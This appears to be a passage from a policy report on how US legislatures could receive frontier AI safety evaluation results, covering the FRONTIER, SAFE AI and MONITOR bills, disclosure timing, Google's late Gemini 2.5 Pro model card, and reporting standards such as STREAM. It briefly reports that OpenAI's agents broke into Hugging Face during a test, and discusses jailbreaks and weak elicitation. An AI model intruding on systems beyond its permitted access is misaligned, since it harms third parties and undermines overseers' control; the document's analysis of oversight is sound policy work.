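The bill also requires developers to provide "the summaries described in this subsection" in a machine-readable format. The subsection does not mention summaries anywhere else, which suggests that the drafters expected developers to condense their results. A machine-readable format would let committee staff collect figures from many reports without copying them by hand, but it would not make the figures comparable. The Under Secretary would have to do that by prescribing the approaches and formats of the reports, which the bill allows but does not require.

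Section 4(e) would prohibit a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression about any of the required subjects. A company might convey a false impression if it published only the lower of two scores like Astra's in biology, knowing that refusals explained much of the gap. It could still rely on an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

A developer may delay publishing its report if it deploys the model under confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security, as long as it sends the report to the Under Secretary. Customers bound to secrecy could then use the model before most members of Congress could read its test results. A developer may also redact the published report on much the same grounds as under SB 53, but it must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

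SB 53 has no such requirement. Under the federal bill, a congressional committee would know that a federal official had the full document and could ask that official for it. The Under Secretary would also receive a summary of the risks from each large developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months. As in California, only staff with a specific need to know could see these summaries, and the agency could cite this limit as a reason to refuse a committee's request.

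From 1 January 2028, section 4(l) requires the Under Secretary to send Congress and the President a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents the office has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. It does not have to include evaluation results or the number of models developers assessed.

The federal bill would yield somewhat richer incident data than California's SB 53, which counts a loss of control only if it injures or kills someone. The federal bill has no such condition, and it also counts any unauthorised access to a model's weights. OpenAI would probably have had to report the intrusion at Hugging Face within 72 hours as a loss of control, though the bill does not define that term. Congress might not have received the yearly report until more than a year later, and the report would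 not have named the company.

### Private verifiers and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess whether their frameworks, governance and safeguards are adequate. It does not create a government test that a model must pass. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessment would go further than the yearly audit, which checks only whether a developer followed its own framework.

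The verifier chooses how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. It has no fixed period with a model before release, and a developer could deploy several models between reports. But if new capabilities undermine an earlier favourable finding, the verifier must send a supplementary report to the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days.

Each regular report must describe the methods, any weaknesses the verifier found, and any material limits on its access. Readers could therefore see whether the verifier had enough time, which they could not tell from OpenAI's account of SecureBio's work. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they consider excessive, but the bill does not give congressional committees that right.

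Under Section 5, the material that the Under Secretary receives from verifiers and developers is exempt from disclosure under FOIA. Journalists and watchdogs therefore could not use FOIA to obtain an unredacted assessment, but Congress could still request one.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on the market for verifiers to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The committees would learn how many verifiers held licences, whether they could meet demand, and how independent they were of the AI industry, but little about any particular model. They could use the report to judge how far to trust the published assessments and whether public money should pay for more testers.

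The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The final order would have to include a written finding with its factual basis, and a technical assessment if the Secretary has published relevant methods. The order could be the most informative account of a dangerous test result produced under the bill, but it would be issued only in an emergency.

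ARI, an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves developers to decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat. The emergency power only partly addresses this objection. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the Secretary within 72 hours, but if the risk falls short of that, a developer could release the model despite an unfavourable assessment.

The bill also would have the Secretary appoint the Under Secretary, apparently without Senate confirmation. Senators would lose a hearing at which they could ask a nominee what evaluation results the office would share. They could restore the hearing with a small amendment.

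### How Trahan's revision would change the bill

Trahan published a section-by-section summary of a revised bill on 19 November. The revision's largest change concerns state law. Section 9(b) of the original bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) explains that the revision would instead preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal law and displace weaker ones.

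ARI has criticised the original bill for preempting state laws immediately when the private verification market would take years to establish. The bill's timetable supports this concern, since the Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules and very large developers have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If the original preemption clause displaced the Illinois audits, Congress could lose access to the audit reports before the federal assessments began. The audits would probably continue under the revision.

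The revision would also expand incident reporting, according to Politico, as summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Developers would face new audits and reporting duties over recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to build their own successors with few people involved. More incident reports would presumably give the Under Secretary more to aggregate for Congress. None of the changes in these accounts would add evaluation results to the yearly report, so the gap in section 4(l) seems likely to remain.

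Rep. Jay Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill by 4 December, although Trahan said they were still talking. His office describes a uniform national standard as one of the original bill's main purposes, and the revision gives up much of that uniformity.

### The SAFE AI, MONITOR and American AI Security bills

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and had a discussion draft by early December. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are deployed internally or externally. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would rely on private verifiers but require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.

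The table uses the House text for the original FRONTIER Act and Hashim and colleagues' comparison for the rest.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who examines models or developers | Who could stop a release | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act, as introduced** | In the House since July | Developers test; yearly auditors check compliance; licensed private verifiers assess the largest developers | Secretary of Commerce, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk | New state duties barred in three areas |
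| **FRONTIER Act, as revised** | Put forward by Trahan without Obernolte's formal support | Private verifiers | The federal government | Kept |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Secretary of Commerce | Kept |
| **MONITOR Act** | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Private verifiers | The federal government, whose approval a release would need | Kept |

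The SAFE AI draft would do the most to create evidence that does not come from the developer. Its tests would also take place before internal use, a stage the public reports under the state laws do not cover. Models would have to meet government standards, which could give legislators a common measure for comparing companies. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timetable because most measures would not take effect for 18 months.

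The draft would also give the testing centre much more power, including the power to require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. If the centre's staff also answered informally to the White House, Congress would need its own access to the test results to judge whether the centre was using these powers properly. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises more transparency from developers and strong government oversight, but neither it nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison mentions reporting test results to Congress. A committee that takes up the draft should ask its sponsors to specify whether Congress would receive the results.

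Under the MONITOR Act, the government would make a decision about every release, and a committee could ask for the reasons and evidence behind it. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, because they could evaluate and report risks. How much Congress learned from such monitors would depend on whom they reported to.

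The American AI Security Act would set a 30-day review period that could be extended by another 30 days. That would give testers far longer than the four business days SecureBio had with Astra. An extension might interest a committee, because an agency that asks for more time may have found something worrying or may have too few staff. Congress could tell which only if the agency had to give its reasons.

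The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would also affect what legislators hear. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. Companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order a shutdown. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have required a report of it. A law drafted this way would miss some of the most serious results of pre-deployment evaluations.

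Lieu is separately drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the testing centre to track how AI systems research and develop later models on their own. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

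### Whether mandatory testing would tell Congress more

For a legislature, the best argument for mandatory testing is that committees would know that the test records exist. Under the June order, a committee may not know whether the government tested a particular model. If a statute required a test and a written report by a certain date, the committee could request that specific report and treat its absence as a violation. Mandatory testing can also cover every company above a threshold, while voluntary testing may leave out the company that a committee has most reason to worry about.

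A test that can block a release gives a developer a reason not to search thoroughly for dangerous abilities. Weak elicitation would produce a reassuring score, and Congress might receive more reports, each less reliable. Companies might share franker information under a voluntary, confidential arrangement because they would risk less by doing so. Weak elicitation is a serious concern where developers run the tests themselves. It is less serious under the SAFE AI draft because government evaluators would do their own elicitation, although they would still depend on the company for access and technical help.

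Candid disclosure to an agency also helps Congress little if the agency withholds the results, as it may under the June order. Mandatory testing could have the same outcome. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary unredacted transparency reports and access to unredacted assessments, but would send Congress only aggregated information on incidents. An amendment to section 4(l) could require the yearly report to list the models that developers assessed, the thresholds those models reached and the limits on outside testers' access. The office would already hold documents containing much of this information, so the extra work should be modest. The more sensitive findings could go to the relevant committees in a closed briefing.

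### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and will take control in January 2027, while President Trump remains in office. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for bipartisan legislation but says its scope and timing are uncertain under divided government. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, notes that the federal proposals for audits, incident reports and pre-deployment evaluations have not yet become law. According to the Associated Press, lawmakers have not agreed on which core ideas to include in a final bill or whether it should override state standards.

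Members of Congress have not settled which committees would receive the information either. Some House Democrats due to lead committees oppose a select panel on AI because it would reduce their jurisdictions, and senators have not decided whether to create a new committee. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress. Caucuses cannot issue subpoenas, so companies and agencies could decline to answer its questions.

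The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Lieu wants his shutdown bill passed before that date. The sponsors of the other bills will probably have to reintroduce them, and that would be a convenient time to add evaluation results to the reports Congress receives.

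## When to disclose

A developer keeps learning about a new model from its staff's first use through months of public use, but the results become harder to act on over time. A legislature should get a short notice some weeks before release, while the company can still change its plans, and a full report on the day the first outside user gets access.

### What a developer knows at each stage

Before internal deployment, a developer usually has automated test scores from unfinished versions of the model. It has few results from external evaluators and often no final safeguards to test. It can still change almost anything, including whether staff get access to the model.

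The argument for early disclosure is that a model can do harm before anyone outside the developer has access to it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a release-day report would have come too late to warn anyone. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that the intrusion and the early evidence about Astra added urgency to the company's work on safeguards at all stages of training. But scores change as training continues, and rivals and thieves learn from a public announcement that the developer has something worth stealing. A confidential notice to an agency avoids most of that risk. The quarterly summaries of internal use under the state laws come closest to such a notice, though they may arrive after the use has begun.

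In the weeks before release, the developer has firmer results and can still strengthen safeguards or postpone the launch. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached the Critical level. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day, 27 days before the release. In it, OpenAI defined the Critical level, listed new security controls and promised tests by government agencies and selected safety organisations, but gave no scores. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls, and later delayed parts of the model's development and release.

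Accounts published at this stage can be incomplete. In a second notice on 1 September, OpenAI described Astra's attack on a "hardened" browser but did not mention that the first build lacked some protections. It disclosed this in the system card two days later. Early notices can also help attackers. OpenAI disclosed that Astra had found two previously unknown software flaws during a test, but did not describe them because it was still reporting them to the maintainers.

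By release day, the developer has the results behind its decision to release the model and has tested the safeguards users will encounter. It can still limit who gets access first. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would make release the deadline, requiring a system card when a company deploys a new model or adds a substantial new capability to an existing one. The proposal would also give companies 30 days to correct a violation, but it doesn't specify when that period begins. If it began at release, a company could publish three weeks late without penalty.

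A release-day report starts to go out of date immediately. OpenAI later corrected the Astra card and added appendices on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on a set of agents called dots. An aide looking for a separate card on Luna could easily miss the appendix. OpenAI also published a short summary, *Safety overview* (2026), on release day. It lacks a sentence about the limits of the alignment tests that appears in the amended card's summary, so a legislator who kept only the short document would miss that caveat.

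After release, a developer can add evidence from real use and from outside testers who needed more time. It can tighten safeguards or withdraw the model, but it cannot undo harm already done or recall a model whose weights it has published. A late first report also leaves readers unsure whether the developer finished its tests before release, a doubt Google faced in 2025.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro case

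Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the announcement by Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, presented it as the company's most intelligent model. Google published no safety report with it, although it had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. (Two press reports on the case misdate the summit to February.)

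When journalists asked why the safety report was missing, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The spokesperson did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. A day later, Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that the report was missing because the release was "experimental".

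The first report, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), is dated 16 April, 22 days after the release. Fortune put its length at six pages. The card compares the model's rate of safety violations with an older Gemini model's and lists the kinds of tests Google ran, but it gives no results on weapons, hacking or loss of control. Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon". The card's benchmark table gives results "as of March 2025" for the version released that month, so Google had at least those scores around the time of release.

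Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have adopted a policy of holding back results until all users had the model. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported his comments the day after the card appeared. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and planned to publish a fuller report once per model family.

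On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google expanded the card to 17 pages with results on dangerous capabilities, according to TIME. The next version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, states that the model reached none of the capability thresholds Google calls critical capability levels, but did reach an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google sets these alerts well below the critical levels as an early warning, and it responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. The first card did not mention this result, which a legislator would have wanted to know about.

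Because the test results in the cards are undated, we cannot tell which of Bankston's explanations is right. In the first card, Google listed the tests under its safety framework among those it held "prior to release". In the May version, it dropped that phrase from the general description of testing and explained that results from Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google may therefore have relied partly on the older model's results when it released the new one, but a change of wording is weak evidence about when the tests took place.

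On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. The press reported 60 signatories, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. They include the former Defence Secretary Lord Browne and other members of both Houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" and asked it to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and name the outside testers of each model with the exact dates of their work.

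Google DeepMind told Nolan that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The company told TIME that the UK AI Security Institute had received the model only after 25 March, though a reader could easily take the statement to Nolan to mean checks before release. The company also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers.

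The signatories had a stronger case on outside testing than on lateness. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* relies on two of the Seoul commitments, neither of which sets a date for publication. The first is to assess a model's risks before deploying it, considering external evaluations "as appropriate", and the second is to explain how outsiders such as governments are involved. PauseAI claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of the first, but it calls the breach of the second explicit because Google had not told reporters whether governments took part. The letter also leaves out the fuller results Google had published four months earlier.

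An open letter has no legal force, and Google's replies to the press about this one did not promise a timetable. But the first clear answer on when the institute got access came at about the same time. A committee could have asked for that date in April, when the answer might still have affected how the model was rolled out. Hassabis has since gone further than the signatories asked, proposing an American body with the power to screen the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

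### When the clock starts

Google's defence depended on what counts as a release. Doshi described experimental rollouts as a limited way to gather feedback before a production launch, when Google would publish the model card. But Google's *The latest AI news we announced in March* confirms that the company made the experimental model available to all Gemini users that month.

Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* gives 17 June 2025 as the model's date of general availability, the stage at which a developer treats a product as finished. By Google's reasoning, the first model card was early because it came 62 days before that date, although the public had already had the model for 22 days. A longer technical report followed in late June, three months after the first release but within two weeks of general availability.

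A rule that starts the disclosure period when anyone outside the company, other than a person engaged to test the model, can use it would prevent this kind of dispute, whatever the company calls the release. California's law exempts outside testing from its reporting duty. A developer might argue that an experimental release is a test, but that would be hard to argue about a free product with hundreds of millions of potential users.

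Limited releases need more care because a small group of customers can look much like testers. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, with paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers to follow within days. Notebookcheck reports that Plus subscribers got the model a day later, though not in the ordinary chat window. OpenAI published the card on the day of the limited release, so it met the strictest reading of the rule. If it had waited for the wider rollout, its first customers would have had the model without the report.

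In the table, the dates for Gemini and Astra come from the companies' pages, except for the date of the expanded Gemini card, 28 April, which comes from TIME. The dates for OpenAI's deep research tool and xAI's Grok 4 also come from TIME, and those for GPT-4.1 come from Kahn and Nolan. A negative gap means the report came first.

| Release | Start of the clock | Safety report | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
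| **OpenAI deep research** | February 2025 | 22 days later | 22 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro**, first public access | 25 March 2025 | Short card on 16 April; dangerous-capability results on 28 April | 22 for the card, 34 for the results |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro**, general availability | 17 June 2025 | The same card and results | −62 for the card, −50 for the results |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro**, May version | 6 May 2025, the date in the version's name | Updated card on 9 May | 3 |
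| **GPT-4.1** | April 2025 | None planned | No report |
| **Grok 4** | July 2025 | None by 29 August | At least 29 |
| **GPT-6 Astra**, limited release | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 |

These releases are too few to rank the companies, but they show how much the gap depends on the starting date. Any comparison between companies therefore has to state which date it uses. In OpenAI's two 2025 entries, the company published the deep research report late but declined to write one for GPT-4.1, which it did not consider a frontier model. A deadline would not have helped with GPT-4.1, because the company had decided that the duty did not apply.

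A short gap does not show how much a report contains. Fortune's reporters found Meta's card for Llama 4 about as brief as Google's first card for Gemini, and a company could publish an almost empty report on time. The table therefore gives separate dates for Google's card and its dangerous-capability results.

### Why yearly reports arrive late

An agency writing a yearly report can compare many releases and knows which problems recurred. Aggregated figures also reveal few secrets. The report's main weakness is that its information is old. Legislators can use it to change a law or a budget, but they can no longer influence the releases it describes.

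METR measures AI progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months using a stricter version of the measure, which requires success 80% of the time.

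With a doubling time of four months, the length of tasks that models can handle doubles three times in a year. If a developer tested a leading model in January and the legislature read the result the following January, the newest models could by then handle tasks about eight times as long. If the tests were spread evenly over the year, the results would be six months old on average, and the newest models could handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as a model tested six months earlier. Any time the agency spends writing and clearing the report makes the results older and increases both multiples.

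The estimated growth in task length over a year depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's figure of 89 days gives a factor of about 17, while the roughly seven months it found for 2019 to 2025 gives about 3. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short for the best models. Task length also does not measure danger. A model that can work eight times as long is not eight times as likely to help with a weapon, and its safeguards may have improved over the same period. The calculation supports only the conclusion that a year-old result is a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

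Over two years, the same arithmetic gives a factor of 64, though that is too long to rely on the trend. Illinois' first yearly report is due two years after most of its Act takes effect. The models such a report covers may also have left the market by then. Google Cloud listed 17 June 2026 as the end date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one year after the model became generally available.

Developers who test at fixed intervals have the same problem, and Google's alert thresholds are one way to handle it. Google sets each alert low enough that if a model stays below it, no model developed before the next round of tests should reach the critical level. The margin between the alert and the critical level therefore has to cover all the progress expected between two rounds. If ability grew in step with task length and doubled every four months, quarterly testing would need a margin of about 1.7 times and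 yearly testing a margin of eight times. Google also tests after exceptional jumps in capability, because the method fails if progress is faster than expected.

Yearly reports to a legislature are adequate for facts that change slowly, such as how many system cards came late or how long external evaluators had with each model. Results that might call for a quick response should reach legislators when the model is released.

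### A calendar counted back from release

The example below assumes a frontier model due for release on Wednesday 30 June 2027. It gives external evaluators the 20 working days recommended by the European Code, counted in US working days, and leaves room for the 30 days of federal access under the June 2026 order. No law requires all of these steps. The developer would send the early disclosures to a named committee contact and publish the full report.

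| Date | Step | What the legislature learns | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **19 May**, six weeks before | Preliminary notice; external evaluators begin | The risk areas under test, any threshold the developer cannot rule out, the testers' names and dates, and the expected release date | A page or two of writing, and the early disclosure of product plans |
| **16 June**, two weeks before | External evaluators finish | Nothing new unless a result changes the notice | Four weeks of a stable test version, staff to support the testers, and possibly a later launch |
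| **23 June**, one week before | Draft of the full report in confidence | The main results, with unfinished tests marked | A tighter writing schedule and the risk of a leak |
| **30 June**, release | Full public report before the first outside user gets access | The final results and the reasons for the release | A postponed launch if the report is not ready |
| **Any later change** | Update before users get the changed version; corrections within a week | What changed, which tests the developer repeated, and the old figures beside the new | Repeated tests and an archive of dated versions |
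| **30 September**, three months after | Short check | A list of changes, or confirmation that there were none | A few hours of staff time |

External testing would add the most delay. SecureBio had four working days with Astra, so a developer that normally allows the same time would have to add 16, or about three weeks. If the length of tasks that frontier models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 13% in three weeks, which roughly indicates how far a company might fall behind a rival that did not wait. The actual delay could be shorter, because outsiders can work while the developer runs its own tests. But if the developer keeps training the model during those weeks, the evaluators' results may no longer apply to the version it releases.

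Developers will sometimes discover a problem after the date for the preliminary notice. OpenAI, for example, reached its conclusion about Astra only 28 days before release and could not have reported it two weeks sooner. In such cases the developer should amend the notice within a day or two and explain why the release date still stands. Waiting for certainty would defeat the purpose of early notice, since OpenAI needed more than three further weeks to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding. But if later tests do not confirm the danger, the developer may have to explain the false alarm to customers and investors, and may be slower to give notice next time.

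The update rule should cover changes to the model and to what it can access, such as new tools, because both can make old results misleading. It need not require developers to repeat every test. For the May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google reran some of the hacking tests because the March version had reached an alert threshold for hacking, and it relied on the March results for the other risk areas. The model card has a separate column for each version, so readers can see which results are new.

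Developers should update a disclosure when their test methods change, even if the model stays the same. In its first card, in April, Google reported that the March version had improved by 12.6% over an older model in following instructions safely. In the May card, after revising its tests, Google reported a 4.3% improvement for the same version and warned that the new figures were not comparable with earlier ones. A legislator who still had the April figure would have thought the improvement almost three times as large. A developer that has kept a list of everyone who received the original can send them corrections with little effort.

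## What the report must contain to be checked

Even a timely report is of little use to a legislature if nobody outside the company can check it. In 2024 Meta summed up its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, saying it had not detected "a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that readers cannot tell from this whether Meta tested the model with or without its safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight companies' reports, Meta's report on Llama 4 mentioned expert-designed tests of whether the model could help people carry out chemical or biological attacks, but did not disclose their scope or method.

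Meta's conclusions may have been correct, but an outsider could not test them without knowing what the company measured, how hard it tried to get a dangerous answer, and what result would have changed its mind.

### What a reader needs alongside a score

A report should name the harm that each test concerns and the kind of person who might cause it. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Specialised laboratory work is a major obstacle for such a group, so a test of laboratory troubleshooting is relevant. The same test would be much less informative about a state weapons programme that already employs virologists.

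A sample question shows readers what a test requires of a model. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 covered a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no sample. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) explain in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that readers therefore could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or reason through a plan.

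Readers also need the number of questions and a measure of uncertainty, because short tests give imprecise scores. On a 33-question test, a model that answered 20 correctly would score 61%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 77%. If the developer's threshold were 70%, the score would be reassuringly below it, but the interval would include values above it. A low average can also include a single dangerous answer, so the report should usually give the best score as well.

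The report should state the form of the questions, because it can change the result. OpenAI tested its o3 model on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version it recommends, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI does not appear to have concealed anything, since it stated which version it used and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards. But readers who didn't know that the easier version might have reached its ceiling would have missed the improvement. The report should also say who or what marked the answers, since automated graders sometimes favour models from their own family.

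The report must identify the exact model version tested, because developers often test unfinished versions that may be less capable than the one they release. Otherwise, readers may mistake an earlier version's score for the released model's. STREAM requires a developer that tested only an earlier version to estimate how much the released version's abilities differ.

The report should describe how the developer elicited the model's capabilities, including the prompts, the tools the model had, the number of attempts and the limits on computing time. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which a single technique, such as training a model to use tools, raised scores to levels that rivaled those of much larger models. If a developer mentions only "custom fine-tuning", an outsider cannot judge whether a determined attacker would elicit more from the model.

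Scores also need a point of comparison. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher on three tests and about the same on the other three. One comparison was unfair to the experts, who had taken a harder version of the test. Still, the human scores give readers a fixed reference point. If a developer compares each model only with the last one, each increase in danger can look small even as the total keeps rising.

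The report should explain how the result led to the decision, including what threshold score would have led to a different decision and whether the developer chose it before testing. Otherwise the developer could set the threshold after seeing the result. A score may also be strong evidence only on one side of the threshold. In one of STREAM's example answers, a score below 60% on an easy multiple-choice test is strong evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability, but a higher score is only a reason to test further.

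Developers usually run several tests, so readers need to know how the results combine. Another STREAM model answer lists five conditions, any three of which would move the AI model to a higher risk level, and states that the developer gave the list to the British and American testing institutes beforehand. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests of Opus 4, but Reed and colleagues would have liked it to explain which combination of results would have changed its conclusion. Companies may reasonably prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole, but they can still publish an indicative list and explain any later departure from it.

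### Results with and without safeguards

Pre-mitigation results estimate what an attacker could do after getting past a model's safeguards, for instance by jailbreaking the model or stealing its weights. Post-mitigation results indicate how much harmful help people can get from the released product. In the invented example below, two developers ask their models the same 100 dangerous questions, and both treat 60 correct answers as the threshold for concern.

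| Model | Correct answers without safeguards | Correct answers with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 80 | 5 |
| **Model B** | 30 | 25 |

Anyone who stole Model A's weights would have a model well above the threshold, so its developer needs strong security and should not publish the weights. A legislator who saw only the results with safeguards would miss this and think Model A the safer of the two. Model B needs further attention too, although the results without safeguards would suggest otherwise, because its safeguards stopped only 5 of the 30 correct answers. If the next version could answer 80 questions and its safeguards let through the same share, users would get about 67 correct answers, which is above the threshold.

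Bowen and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue for reporting both results. They would consider releasing a model like A as an online service with restrictions. A model like B might be safe to release now, but it would need better safeguards before its successor is released. A model with dangerous abilities and weak safeguards should not be released in any form until the developer strengthens them. If a model has neither dangerous abilities nor weak safeguards, even publishing its weights may be safe, although the tests may have missed something.

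An early-2025 survey of company disclosures found that few developers reported results for their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for weapons tests of its o1 model. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude without saying how often they still refused, and did not report how the safeguarded versions performed. Google reported dangerous-capability results only for the safeguarded Gemini 1.5, although customers could remove its safeguards by retraining it on data of their choice. Meta described some hacking tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests. DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no detailed results of either kind. External evaluators also mostly tested safeguarded models, possibly because companies gave them nothing else.

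The paper also reports an experiment on four models. Each model's knowledge was estimated from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough for safeguarded models to answer. Some of the questions were then turned into 39 openly dangerous requests to measure how often the models complied. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on knowledge, compared with 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and the other three with 10–15%.

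The o1 model looks as worrying as GPT-4o when judged only by knowledge, but much like Claude and Gemini when judged only by compliance. The conclusions also depend on the threshold, since two models would exceed a limit of 60% and none would exceed a limit of 80%. The paper does not present these results as safety assessments. The researchers had no access to unsafeguarded versions, and with only 39 requests, each one shifts the compliance rate by more than two percentage points. The experiment is better evidence that knowledge and compliance can diverge than of how dangerous any of the models was.

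Bowen and colleagues argue that measuring how well a model refuses is useful even if the model cannot do anything dangerous and that alone is enough to show it is safe, because the results show whether the safeguards will be ready for a more capable model. This is especially relevant to legislators, who are making rules for later models as well as the current one. Creating a version without safeguards is risky because someone might steal it, but Bowen and colleagues think tight security and restricted access can deal with this. The cost could be considerable for a small developer that would not otherwise build such a version.

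Neither result shows how well the safeguards withstand a deliberate attack, since a model that refuses every plain request may still comply when jailbroken. Bowen and colleagues therefore also want developers to test whether people can get around the safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes all three kinds of evidence, so the survey is out of date for at least one company.

### STREAM and the reports of spring 2025

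STREAM turns most of these requirements into a checklist of 28 criteria. They cover the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, baselines, and the interpretation of the results. Some apply only in certain cases, such as when humans grade the answers. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies to develop it.

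A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting only the stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. For example, a confidence interval meets the minimum for uncertainty, but full credit also requires the number of times the developer ran the test. The information must be in the report itself, even if it is available in a paper about the test, so that a committee aide doesn't have to search several documents for it.

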